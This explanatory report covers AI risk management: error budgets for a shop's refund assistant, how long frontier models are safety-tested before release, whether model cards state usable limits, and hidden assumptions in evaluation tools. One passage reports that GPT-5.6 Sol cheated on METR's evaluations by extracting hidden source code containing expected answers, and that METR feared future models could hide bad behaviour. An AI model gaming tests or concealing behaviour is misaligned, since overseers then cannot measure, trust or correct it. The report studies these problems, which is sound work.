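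Suppose the shop sets a target of 99% correct decisions over the assistant's next 20,000, which will take 25 weeks. That gives it a budget of 200 errors. In the October sample, excluding damage claims, the assistant got 8 of 960 cases wrong, or 0.83%. At that rate, it would make about 167 errors in 25 weeks and stay within the budget.

In the first week, however, the supplier changes the model, and the assistant starts approving returns that are long past the deadline. By Friday it has made 150 wrong decisions.

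| | At the start | After the first week |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions still to come | 20,000 | 19,200 |
| Errors left in the budget | 200 | 50 |
| Error rate that would just meet the target | 1% | 0.26% |
| How long the budget lasts at 0.83% | 30 weeks | 7.5 weeks |

Under the basic rule the team can keep adding features, because it still has 50 errors left. Even if it repairs the fault over the weekend, ordinary errors will use up the budget in the ninth week, and new features must then stop for about four months. So the shop should add a rule about how fast the budget is used, for example that feature work stops at once if a single week uses more than a quarter of it. The developers would then spend the second week finding out why the nightly tests did not lead anyone to switch the assistant off.

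The operations director still has to decide what to do about the other 24 weeks. The team could try to reduce the error rate to 0.26%, or hand more decisions to staff. The director could also declare the first week exceptional and start a new budget, which may be fair if the supplier was at fault. If the director does this every time, the developers will soon stop taking the budget seriously.

An error budget also depends on somebody finding the errors. If staff re-checked 50 randomly chosen decisions a week, they would find about nine wrong ones in a week as bad as the first. They would find none in about two out of three ordinary weeks. These checks would reveal a sudden collapse, but a slow decline could use up the budget unnoticed.

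The Central Digital and Data Office uses accuracy floors instead. A service that decides people's eligibility must get at least 92% of test cases right and must pause if it falls below that. The shop's assistant got 81% of decisions right in its bad week, which suggests it would have failed such a test. But an assistant that was wrong 3% of the time could stay above the floor for years, while an error budget would stop new features after about eight weeks.

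Neither method suits a catastrophic risk. A late refund and a leaked home address each count as one error, and a team gets extra time from the budget only after the errors have happened. A laboratory can't set an acceptable number of users who get help with a biological weapon.

### How long frontier laboratories test

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing its most powerful models from months to days. The article, reproduced in Goldbach's *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (2025), drew on eight people familiar with the company's testing. Some testers had less than a week to check o3, which OpenAI hoped to release the following week. Testers of GPT-4 had six months before its launch in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The sources blamed competitive pressure for the shorter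 testing time.

OpenAI replied that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the process, and that it tested models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. It also reported that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the results for o3 and concluded that the model did not reach the "High" risk threshold in any of the three tracked categories.

Automation may well explain part of the change, since a machine can run tests overnight that used to take people weeks. But it doesn't answer the GPT-4 tester's point, because an automated test measures what somebody has already thought of. A persuasive reply would have shown that the faster tests could find in days what GPT-4's testers took two months to find. The article also described safety tests on earlier versions of a model that OpenAI later updated. A former employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the versions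 were "basically identical" to the released ones.

OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update two weeks after the report. The update is weak evidence for the critics, because more days of tests that didn't cover sycophancy might have changed nothing.

More systematic evidence comes from how long outside evaluators get to test models before release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the published figures up to April 2026. An AI model did the research and miclchen only spot-checked it, but most entries quote the evaluators' reports or the companies' system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests at release. Two entries match METR's own published accounts: it received a version of GPT-4.5 a week before release and had access to GPT-5 four weeks before release.

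| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier version |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work; access 4 weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access 7 days before release |
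| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

All of these periods are short compared with GPT-4's six months. METR had more time with GPT-5 than with the models released six months earlier, so the periods don't show a steady decline. These are only the published figures, and they exclude the companies' own testing, which may have lasted much longer.

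Sometimes a short testing period produces no assessment. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before release. It expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that in April the UK institute could not verify that the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked. The release went ahead without that verification, and the article points out that companies have no obligation to listen to such evaluators.

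### What the rules say about time

European rules are the most specific. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies to developers whose models could cause harm on a very large scale. miclchen quotes the code's Appendix 3.4 on evaluation time: "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks". AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially novel systems. Of the nine entries in the table, only GPT-5 comes close to that figure. Its four weeks of access contained 20 working days, though METR's evaluation took three weeks.

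The word "most" leaves room for shorter tests, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary (2025), companies that sign must use outside evaluators unless a model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or they can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. A company in a hurry could contact evaluators too late for any to be available and still claim it had made reasonable efforts.

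The Code also requires companies to run lighter evaluations, such as automated ones, throughout a model's life, at trigger points they define themselves. A trigger can be a date, an amount of computing power used in training, a stage of development or a widening of access. Companies must complete a full risk assessment before release and again under certain later conditions, but they don't have to redo the parts that still apply. Letting companies choose their own triggers is a weakness, but the Code requires them to justify the choice in a document that the EU's AI Office can read in full.

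A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Thirty days is the maximum, so two days of access would also fit the framework. Europe's normal minimum of 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, is close to that maximum. Callahan's *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway* reports that the government cleared GPT-5.6 under the voluntary framework on 26 June and that the model went live on 9 July.

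The main problem with testing GPT-5.6 Sol was that it often cheated, and more days of testing would not have solved this. METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's time horizon, meaning how long a task would take a skilled person if the model succeeds at it half the time. The model cheated, for instance, by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust.

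METR was also concerned that future models might learn to hide bad behaviour better. It thought evaluators could not check for this in a traditional test before release, because they would need deep access to a company's internal systems. A rule that guarantees 20 days with a finished model therefore protects only some of the important testing.

### What developers put first

Ordinary teams have no Code of Practice to set their testing window, so the time depends on what the developers and their managers consider urgent. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers from different teams about the agentic products they had worked on. Before the hour-long interview, each developer rated how relevant a list of risks was to their product. During it, they ranked five of those risks and explained the order. They then diagrammed one risk their team had tried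 to reduce, showing its causes, its consequences and the controls against each.

The developers ranked risks mainly by their effect on the product's success. Fourteen talked about how well the agent did its task, 13 about whether people would use it, 12 about failures after release and 11 about breaking regulations. They paid less attention to harms further from the product, such as lost jobs.

Twenty-two of the 35 mentioned the engineering effort as a reason for putting off work on a risk, 12 mentioned the loss of performance, 10 competing business priorities and 9 time pressure. One said that the team had limited engineering capacity and had "prioritized other functionalities first". Fifteen described risks that they thought were partly somebody else's responsibility, such as a fault in another team's tool.

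Some of the other 26 developers may also have lacked time. The interviewers asked open questions and counted who raised each subject, so a developer could have faced deadlines without mentioning them. All the participants worked for one company and had experience of dealing with these risks, so they were probably more careful than most. Three of the researchers who analysed the interviews also worked for IBM.

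Even so, the answers help to explain why time reserved for testing can be wasted. Ten developers struggled to assess risks at all, for reasons such as lacking correct answers to test against. One, who worked on a legal product, saw almost no way to tell whether an output was right. Three more days of testing would help that team little unless a lawyer joined it.

The interviews partly support each camp. Regulation led developers to give risks higher priority, as supporters of frameworks would expect. Engineers can point to the 22 interviewees who complained about engineering cost, which good tools might reduce. And if developers rank risks by commercial success, somebody outside the team has to draw attention to the harms that don't affect sales.

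### Do AI coding tools free time for testing?

If AI writes code much faster, a team could spend the time it saves on testing. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what one software company did with the extra speed. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the team has accepted). The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

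The company almost exactly doubled its output per developer in the tenth month. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Much of the checking moved to AI reviewers, which went from covering 19% of pull requests to 84%.

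People at the company still reviewed more code in total than before. But if the share without human review rose from 11% to 32% while the volume tripled, roughly nine times as many changes were merged without human review (3.1 × 32 / 11). The target counted only merged changes, so managers could not see this increase from it.

The quality figures are more reassuring. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and fixes soon after a merge did not become more common. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but warn that these measures miss many defects, security incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. Dubach, in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, mentions less favourable evidence from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, which has linked AI use to both faster delivery and greater instability.

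A much larger study suggests that people's time now limits output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with similar developers from a year earlier. Using all the available kinds of AI tool raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by only 30%.

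Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a standard economic model, in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more code is a poor replacement for people's work on it. For a single stage in which code *C* and human effort *H* have equal weight (a simplification), output is

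*Y* = (½*C*^(−3) + ½*H*^(−3))^(−1/3).

If *C* and *H* both start at 1, so does *Y*. Doubling the code alone raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. Doubling both code and human effort doubles output.

The study doesn't record how many hours people spent on testing, and it leaves out most software that companies build for their own use. But its findings fit what happened at the company that He and colleagues studied, where people could not check changes as fast as AI helped to write them. The refund team could have the same problem with its test set. If AI tools raised the team's output from 10 changes a fortnight to 20, a set large enough for 32 results would be used up in about three weeks instead of six, and somebody would have to decide the correct answers for a new one.

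AI can take over some of the checking, but people may then check too little themselves. *Counting the Bandages* describes an experiment in which a reviewer of AI-written briefs could look up the figures. When the instructions gave the AI's error rate as 3% instead of the true 30%, 29 of 40 reviews included no lookup, and 22.5% of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true rate, every review included a lookup and no wrong figure reached the client. Trusting the AI too much saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes of later work. Those totals depend on times set in the experiment, and trusting the AI too much would have saved time overall if each mistake had taken less than about 95 minutes to fix.

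He and his colleagues advise companies to set targets for how much code people review and how closely, alongside any target for output. They also suggest deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review. Without such a decision, the time AI saves is likely to go into more features, because the company is counting those.

### Evidence that would settle the question

None of these studies compares testing time with what went wrong after release. That comparison would require companies to publish, for each release, the hours people spent on testing, the days between the last change and the launch, and the serious faults that users found in the following months.

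Even then, a simple comparison could mislead, because companies test their riskiest releases longest, and the releases with the most testing might also have the most incidents. It would be fairer to assign releases of similar, modest risk at random to a long or a short testing window. Suppose a serious fault gets through in 20% of releases with a short window and 10% with a long one. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 200 releases in each group. The shop makes 26 releases a year, so it would need 15 years, but forty similar companies could do it together in about five months.

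Frontier laboratories release too few models for such an experiment, and nobody should choose at random how thoroughly to test a dangerous model. Laboratories could instead publish the date of each serious discovery by testers. If nearly all the discoveries came in the first week, a short testing period would be easier to defend. If testers were still finding dangerous capabilities in the last days before launch, as they might have been with GPT-4 after only two months, the company probably stopped too soon.

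## Do written limits get read and acted on?

Suppose the shop's team has time to test the refund assistant and finds that it often misjudges messages in Spanish. The finding helps customers only if someone writes it down and the operations director reads it and changes who handles those messages.

People who favour frameworks want the organisation to require a written record of a system's limits. NIST's subcategory on knowledge limits calls for documentation that helps people make decisions and act on them. Supporters of independent challenge also want this record, because a reviewer can't easily question a weakness that nobody has mentioned. Sceptics think developers fill in these documents mainly to show that they have done so. They also think that few people read them, and that a tidy document can make a poorly tested system look safe.

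### What the standard documents ask about limits

Researchers designed the best-known formats in 2018 and 2019. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed a standard record for datasets, on the grounds that a model is unlikely to work well in conditions that differ from the data used to develop it. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019, describe trained models. IBM's FactSheets are modeled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a company states what its product does and which requirements it meets.

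The leading laboratories now publish system cards, which cover a model and the software and safeguards around it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that people often call these documents "model cards" too. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) suggests that the list of known weaknesses is perhaps the most useful part of a system card, because an organisation adopting the system can add controls to compensate for them.

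European law requires high-risk systems to have technical documentation and instructions for use. The EU's Code of Practice adds a Model Documentation Form for general-purpose models.

| Document | Subject | What it covers about limits | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset | How people collected the data, and tasks for which it is unsuitable | Developers choosing data |
| Model card | A trained model | Uses outside its scope, results for separate groups and conditions, other caveats | People choosing a model |
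| FactSheet | An AI service | The supplier's statement on purpose, performance, safety and security | Customers |
| System card | A released AI system | Test results, risks and known weaknesses | Customers and the public |
| Technical documentation (AI Act, Annex IV) | A high-risk system | Limits of performance, accuracy for specific groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes, signed and dated test reports | Regulators |
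| Instructions for use (AI Act, Article 13) | A high-risk system | Expected accuracy, circumstances that could reduce it, foreseeable misuse that could cause harm | Organisations using the system |
| Model Documentation Form | A general-purpose model | Intended and restricted uses | Regulators and companies building on the model |

Of these, only the instructions for use bind the reader. Once the delayed rules apply, Article 26 of the AI Act will require organisations using a high-risk system to follow them. The Model Documentation Form is weaker on limits. It mostly records how a company built and distributes its model, and it has no field for measured failure rates, even though Article 53 is meant to ensure that companies building on the model understand its limitations. NIST has also been working on a standard for documenting datasets and models, as part of a "zero drafts" project started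 in 2025 to give standards bodies an early text.

### Turning a vague warning into a usable limit

A team can complete most of these documents without telling anyone much. *Knowledge Cards* (2026) points out that a model card may describe limits in prose, for the system as a whole. Suppose the shop's release notes said that the assistant "may make mistakes in some languages", and the operations director had to decide by 19 October whether staff should handle messages in Spanish. The director could not tell from the notes whether Spanish was one of those languages, or whether the assistant got one message in a thousand wrong or one in five, and so left the Spanish messages with the assistant.

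Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, a model that finds people, bags and faces in images, is much better. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, single it out for stating that the model may fail when an object is smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, when more than 20% of it is hidden, or when the lighting is dark. Someone planning to put a camera in a dim car park can learn from the card, before buying anything, that the model may fail there.

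A usable limit needs the condition it applies to, a measured failure rate with its uncertainty, a note of what nobody tested, the consequence, an owner, and the event that would make the entry out of date. Without that event, readers can't tell a current fault from one the team has already fixed.

To write such an entry, the shop's team randomly picks 150 past Spanish messages, leaving out damage claims because staff already decide those. Two clerks who read Spanish independently work out the correct decision for each, at a total cost of $500. The assistant refuses 50 of the requests and approves 100, and 12 of its decisions are wrong.

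| Part | Entry on 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Condition | The customer writes mostly or entirely in Spanish |
| Measured failure rate | 12 of 150 decisions wrong, about 1 in 12 (8%; 95% confidence interval about 4% to 14%); 9 of the 12 refused a refund that the policy allows |
| Not tested | Messages that mix Spanish and English; returns of furniture; all other languages except English |
| Consequence | At 50 such requests a week, about three customers wrongly lose a refund and one gets a refund that the policy forbids |
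| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Out of date when | The team changes the instructions, the supplier changes the model or the shop changes its returns policy; otherwise on 1 February 2027 |

The overall error rate would not have revealed this, because only 50 of the roughly 800 requests the assistant decides each week are in Spanish. Even with 8% of those 50 wrong, the overall rate is about 1.3%, within the shop's 2% limit.

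With this entry, the director can send every Spanish message to staff for about $4,300 a year. Nine of the 12 errors were refusals, so staff could instead check only the refusals, about 17 a week, for $1,400 a year. If they corrected every wrong refusal, 3 errors in 150 would remain, or 2%, though three errors are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The director chooses this option, but would have had no reason to pay for either one after reading only the original sentence.

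### How often developers write limits down

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, looked at 74,970 models that developers had uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by October 2022. Only 32,111 had a model card, though those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Developers had filled in the training section in 74.3% of the cards and the limitations section in 17.4%. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section, and about nine in ten of those sections included a disclaimer, typically one like "not intended for production". Such a disclaimer protects the developer but does little to help someone choose between two models.

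Bhat and colleagues read 132 documents by hand, because a keyword search can find a section but can't measure its quality. Thirty of the documents described models on GitHub and did not mention model cards. Only 32% of the 132 explained when people should not use the model. On average, the Hugging Face cards contained about as much of the recommended information as the 30 GitHub documents, so calling a page a "model card" seems to have achieved little. The audit did not check whether the information was correct.

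Practice may have improved since then. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found text on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular Hugging Face cards. But the sample is small, and a card that described only the intended use would have counted. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) compared ethical guidelines with earlier studies of model cards and ten actual cards. It found that developers wrote mostly about their models' capabilities and reliability, and overlooked fairness, explainability and users' autonomy.

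Large companies have people to write these documents, but they still publish selectively. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on how much they disclosed about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41. Part of that fall comes from changes to the index. The team made several requirements stricter, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which got 14 each. But some companies also disclosed less than before. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't.

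Wan and colleagues' findings about testing are more relevant to a team like the shop's. Companies tended to publish results on capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A customer therefore can't tell how much of a good score comes from questions that were in the training data, and the card should state that limit.

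Some cards also appear too late to inform the first customers. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

### What readers do with the documents

Liang and colleagues also tested whether more detailed cards increase downloads. They chose 42 popular models with no card or a very short one, and a Hugging Face employee wrote a detailed card for each, which took about 40 minutes. They compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards were added with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. In one batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29%, with a confidence interval from 11% to 48%, while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the other batch, of 26 models, downloads rose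 by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in this second batch.

Even a clear rise in downloads would not show that anyone had acted on a stated limit. If someone reads that a model fails on medical text and decides not to use it in a clinic, that lowers the download count. The new cards also contained instructions and other useful information, any of which could have attracted users.

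In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) asked engineers to think aloud while they worked with unfamiliar data for facial recognition, and gave some of them a datasheet. Those who had one noticed ethical problems earlier and more often, and relied on it heavily to understand those problems. Twenty-three engineers took part, and all but one of those given a datasheet opened it, according to a summary by Mishra (2021). This is good evidence that engineers can use a datasheet when it is in front of them and a researcher is listening, but weaker evidence that a busy developer would go and find one.

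People outside engineering seem to do better with a short document. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) asked 235 AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public to write an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system. Participants received either a full impact assessment or a short card with the risks and benefits in plain language. In all three groups, those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. However, a well-argued email can still recommend the wrong decision, and nobody in the study had a deadline or budget that depended on the answer.

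At a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology observed that decision makers usually have to choose quickly, without deep expertise in everything they are weighing. A long system card suits them badly, even if it is honest.

Some organisations have tried to use model documentation when making decisions. *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (2025) describes how Fontys ICT, a department of a Dutch university of applied sciences, uses model cards to decide which models to offer and to show students each model's limits when they choose one. The department expects repeated use to build better habits but has not yet tested this.

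The US has made cards compulsory in healthcare, on a much larger scale. Since January 2025, companies that sell electronic health record systems have had to disclose 31 facts about the AI products they distribute, according to DIHI's *'Model Facts' v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*. These include the intended use, target patients, known risks and how the developer validated the product (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026).

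In January 2026, the US health department proposed abolishing the requirement. The proposal, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, says the changes should reduce burdens and costs for developers and healthcare providers. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) objects that this would weaken oversight when two-thirds of clinicians already use AI in their work. HealthLeaders reports that the California Attorney General (2026), who compares the cards to nutrition labels, also opposed the change, arguing that it would make it harder for providers to comply with laws against discrimination. The change was still a proposal in August. Both sides could learn more from a count of how often hospitals had rejected or restricted a product because of its card.

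### The UK's English tests

In 2019 the National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, published an investigation of the English-test case, in which officials cancelled visas without understanding the software's error rate. Its account is fuller than MITRE's.

After an undercover television report in 2014 exposed cheating at test centres, the testing company ETS used voice recognition and human listeners to check more than 58,000 tests taken in the UK. It classed 58% of them as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, lacked the expertise to validate these results and started cancelling visas without first getting an expert opinion on the voice evidence.

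The 97% figure should have prompted questions, because it meant that either almost everybody had cheated or the method was casting suspicion on many honest people. Suppose 20,000 of the tests were honest. If the method wrongly classed 1% of those as invalid, the Home Office would have had grounds to cancel the visas of about 200 innocent people. If it wrongly classed 10%, the number would have been about 2,000. An official who knew the error rate was 10% would have had a strong reason to demand more evidence in each case.

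The National Audit Office was more cautious than MITRE about the scale of the harm. It saw evidence of widespread cheating, but thought it was difficult to estimate how many people the Home Office had wrongly accused. This is partly because the Home Office acted first, and people who had left the country had few ways to clear their names.

The case is strong evidence that acting on software results without an error rate can do serious harm. It is weaker evidence that documenting the rate would have helped, since ministers under pressure to respond to a scandal might have ignored it. A rule against cancelling visas based on the software's result alone would have protected people more reliably.

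### Prompts, automatic records and limits in software

Bhat and colleagues tried having data scientists document a model while they work on it, rather than afterwards in the kind of form sceptics often have in mind. They built DocML, an add-on for the notebooks in which data scientists write and run code. It shows the sections of a model card beside the code, with short explanations and examples, and warns the user about empty sections before export.

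Sixteen people took part in the experiment, eight with DocML and eight without. Each received an incomplete model card that contradicted the code in three places. Three people with DocML added a discussion of ethics, and nobody without it did. With groups this small, that could easily be luck. If three of the 16 were going to write about ethics anyway, all three would be in the DocML group by chance one time in ten. The tool also didn't help people find mistakes. The DocML group corrected 9 of its 24 contradictions, and the other group corrected 10. So prompts may lead people to cover more topics without making their writing more accurate. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't properly test prompting in a laboratory, because they had just reminded both groups about model cards.

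Another response is to generate the record from the tests. Liang and colleagues found that only 639 of the 32,111 cards had a section on environmental impact, and model-building software had apparently inserted 542 of those sections automatically. The shop needs something similar for its entry on Spanish. Its developers make about ten changes a fortnight, so if each change makes the entry out of date, a handwritten version would last little more than a day. The release software could run the 150 Spanish cases every night and update the failure rate, with a fresh sample from time to time.

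Software can also find some of the gaps, but only in categories that someone has programmed it to count. For example, it could compare the languages in last week's requests with those in the test set and list any that are missing. If 20 customers wrote in Portuguese and the test set had none, the gap would appear in the record the next morning, even if nobody had thought of Portuguese.

Software can also enforce a limit without anyone reading it. *Policy Cards* (2025) proposes machine-readable rules for AI agents, because existing cards describe how developers trained and tested a system but not how it must behave in use. At the shop, a few lines of code could detect Spanish and send each proposed refusal to a clerk. This is the most reliable of the approaches for the cases it covers, but the language detector will make mistakes, so the team has to test it too.

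Some limits are much easier to enforce than others. A program can enforce PeopleNet's minimum object size by rejecting anything smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, but to tell whether more than 20% of a person is hidden, it would have to estimate what isn't visible. Code also can't help with decisions people make before the system runs. If the shop's marketing department plans to advertise in Spanish next spring, someone has to read the entry and realise that 50 messages a week could become 500.

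### An experiment on real decisions

Existing studies measure downloads, emails and what engineers notice, so they cannot show whether written limits change real decisions. A large company or government department that considers many AI products each year could find out by giving half of its decision makers the supplier's usual card and the other half the same card plus full entries like the one for Spanish. It would then record whether they rejected the product, restricted its use or added a control. If 30% of the first group and 50% of the second took any of these steps, about 95 decisions in each group would be enough to detect the difference reliably.

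The experiment should include products whose limits don't matter for the planned use. Otherwise, people who are put off by any limit would look like careful readers. A few months later, the organisation should also check how often staff were using each product in the conditions flagged in its entry.

If full entries changed decisions and ordinary cards did not, regulators would have a reason to demand failure rates and expiry conditions instead of general prose. If neither changed decisions, teams would do better to spend the 40 minutes a good card takes on writing the limit into the software.

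The shop makes too few decisions for such a study, but it can run a drill. If the operations director agrees, the risk manager could slip into one release file a limit that plainly rules out the release, and see whether anyone objects before the release date.

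## Can risk managers see the assumptions that tools bring in?

On 16 November 2026, the shop's risk manager reads in a one-line result that the AI model the team uses as an automated judge has flagged 4% of the refund assistant's replies as misleading about the returns policy. The operations director accepts up to 5%, so the assistant appears to be within its limit. But the judge misses some misleading replies. Suppose it also wrongly flags 1% of the replies that aren't misleading. If it catches 70% of the misleading ones, the true rate is about 4.3%. If it catches only half, the true rate is about 6.1%, which is over the limit. A risk manager who has only the 4% figure can't tell these cases apart, and may not realise they need to ask how accurate the judge is.

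Engineers can fairly answer that the shop would know even less without the judge. It graded 2,000 replies overnight, and a clerk would need more than three weeks to read that many. The software also stores the judge's instructions and every verdict, so a reviewer can examine them later, which isn't possible with a clerk's general impression.

Sceptics think tools often turn unexamined choices into numbers that look settled. A risk manager will probably ask why if an engineer says "it seems fine", but won't question a result of 4% against a limit of 5%. Stored settings are little help to a reader who doesn't know which ones matter.

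Most advice on disclosing tools' assumptions is written for readers other than risk managers. MITRE says that buyers, users, policymakers and independent reviewers need to know developers' assumptions, but it does not list the person inside the organisation who has to accept the risk.

### What data scientists made of their tools

Even trained specialists misread their tools. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists using two interpretability tools, which chart how much each input affects a model's predictions. They watched 11 people at work and surveyed 197 more. The participants trusted the tools too much and misused them. One reasoned that a publicly available tool must be doing something right. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

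Fairness toolkits calculate whether a model treats groups of people differently. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) found that practitioners needed more help fitting these calculations to their own product and explaining the results to colleagues in other jobs.

Both studies are several years old and concern tools for an earlier generation of models. The participants were also new to the software and might have become more careful with practice. But they could see the charts and settings, while a risk manager usually gets a sentence that someone else wrote after looking at them.

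### Where tool-driven assumptions come from

Most tool-driven assumptions, which a team makes without deciding to, come from one of seven sources:

| Source | What a team may take for granted | How to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | The setting suits this system | List the settings nobody chose and try other values |
| Software that runs the tests | A failed test means the AI system failed | Read a sample of the failures |
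| Automated judges | The verdicts are correct | Compare them with people's verdicts |
| A different interface | Users get the same system as the testers | Repeat some tests the way users would |
| Summary dashboards | The average describes every case | Look at the figures behind the average |
| Unannounced supplier changes | The same model name means the same model | Repeat fixed cases on a schedule |
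| Tests or analyses written by AI | The tests check what the team intended | Have a person work out some answers independently |

Default settings are the easiest to overlook because the software runs without anyone changing them. For example, scikit-learn, a popular free machine learning library, adds a penalty to logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Unless the user turns it off, the penalty shrinks the estimated effect of each input. This often improves predictions, but an analyst who reports those effects to a risk manager may be understating them without knowing it.

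A safety filter can have the wrong setting too. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's classifiers for bioweapon content were inactive in these chats over 11 months. In its August risk report, the company downgraded its February verdict. Test results don't show whether a filter is switched on in a given conversation, so a risk manager needs evidence of where it is running as well as how accurate it is.

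The software that runs the tests can greatly change a score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce published research. A researcher then found several faults in the test, including a marking program that rejected the answer 96.12 because it expected 96.124991 and further digits. The score rose to 95% after the faults were fixed and a less restrictive program connected the model to its tools. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found a smaller effect on a programming benchmark, where scores differed by 6 percentage points between the test computers with the least and the most resources.

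Faults like these usually make a model look less capable than it is. That is annoying for a company that wants to advertise its model, but dangerous when the test checks whether the model can help someone build a weapon. A risk manager who saw a score of 42% on such a test might approve a release they would have stopped if the score had been 95%.

Automated judges have their own biases, including sensitivity to the order in which answers appear. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to choose the better of two answers, then swapped their order and asked again. With the standard instructions, GPT-4 reached the same verdict only 65% of the time. Today's judges are much better models, but a team still has to measure how often its own judge is wrong.

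For summaries, the best-documented case involves simple arithmetic and no AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme took people's income over a longer period, divided it evenly across fortnights and treated the result as what they had earned in each one. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, and had no income and claimed benefits for the other half. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would treat them as having earned money while on benefits and calculate a debt. Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, puts the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against roughly 433,000 people. An average on a dashboard can mislead in the same way. If the refund assistant makes more errors with furniture and fewer with books, its overall error rate may not change.

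A test score can reflect both a supplier's change to a model and a fault in the test. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%. The share of programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Whether the model had become worse depended on how people used it. Someone copying the code from a chat window would hardly have noticed the marks, but a company that fed the code straight into other software would have had a serious failure.

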